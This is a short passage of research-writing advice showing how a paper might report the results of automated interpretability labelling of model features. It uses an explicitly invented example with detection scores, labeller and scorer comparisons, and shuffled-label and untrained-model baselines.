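A paper can report most of this in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "We drew 1,000 features at random and counted the 80 dead ones as failures. With the subject model as labeller and an unrelated model as scorer, 62% of the 1,000 features (±3 points) reached a detection score of 0.8 against near-misses. The share was 68% when the subject model did both jobs and 59% when it did neither. It was 2% with shuffled labels and 35% on an untrained copy of the model."
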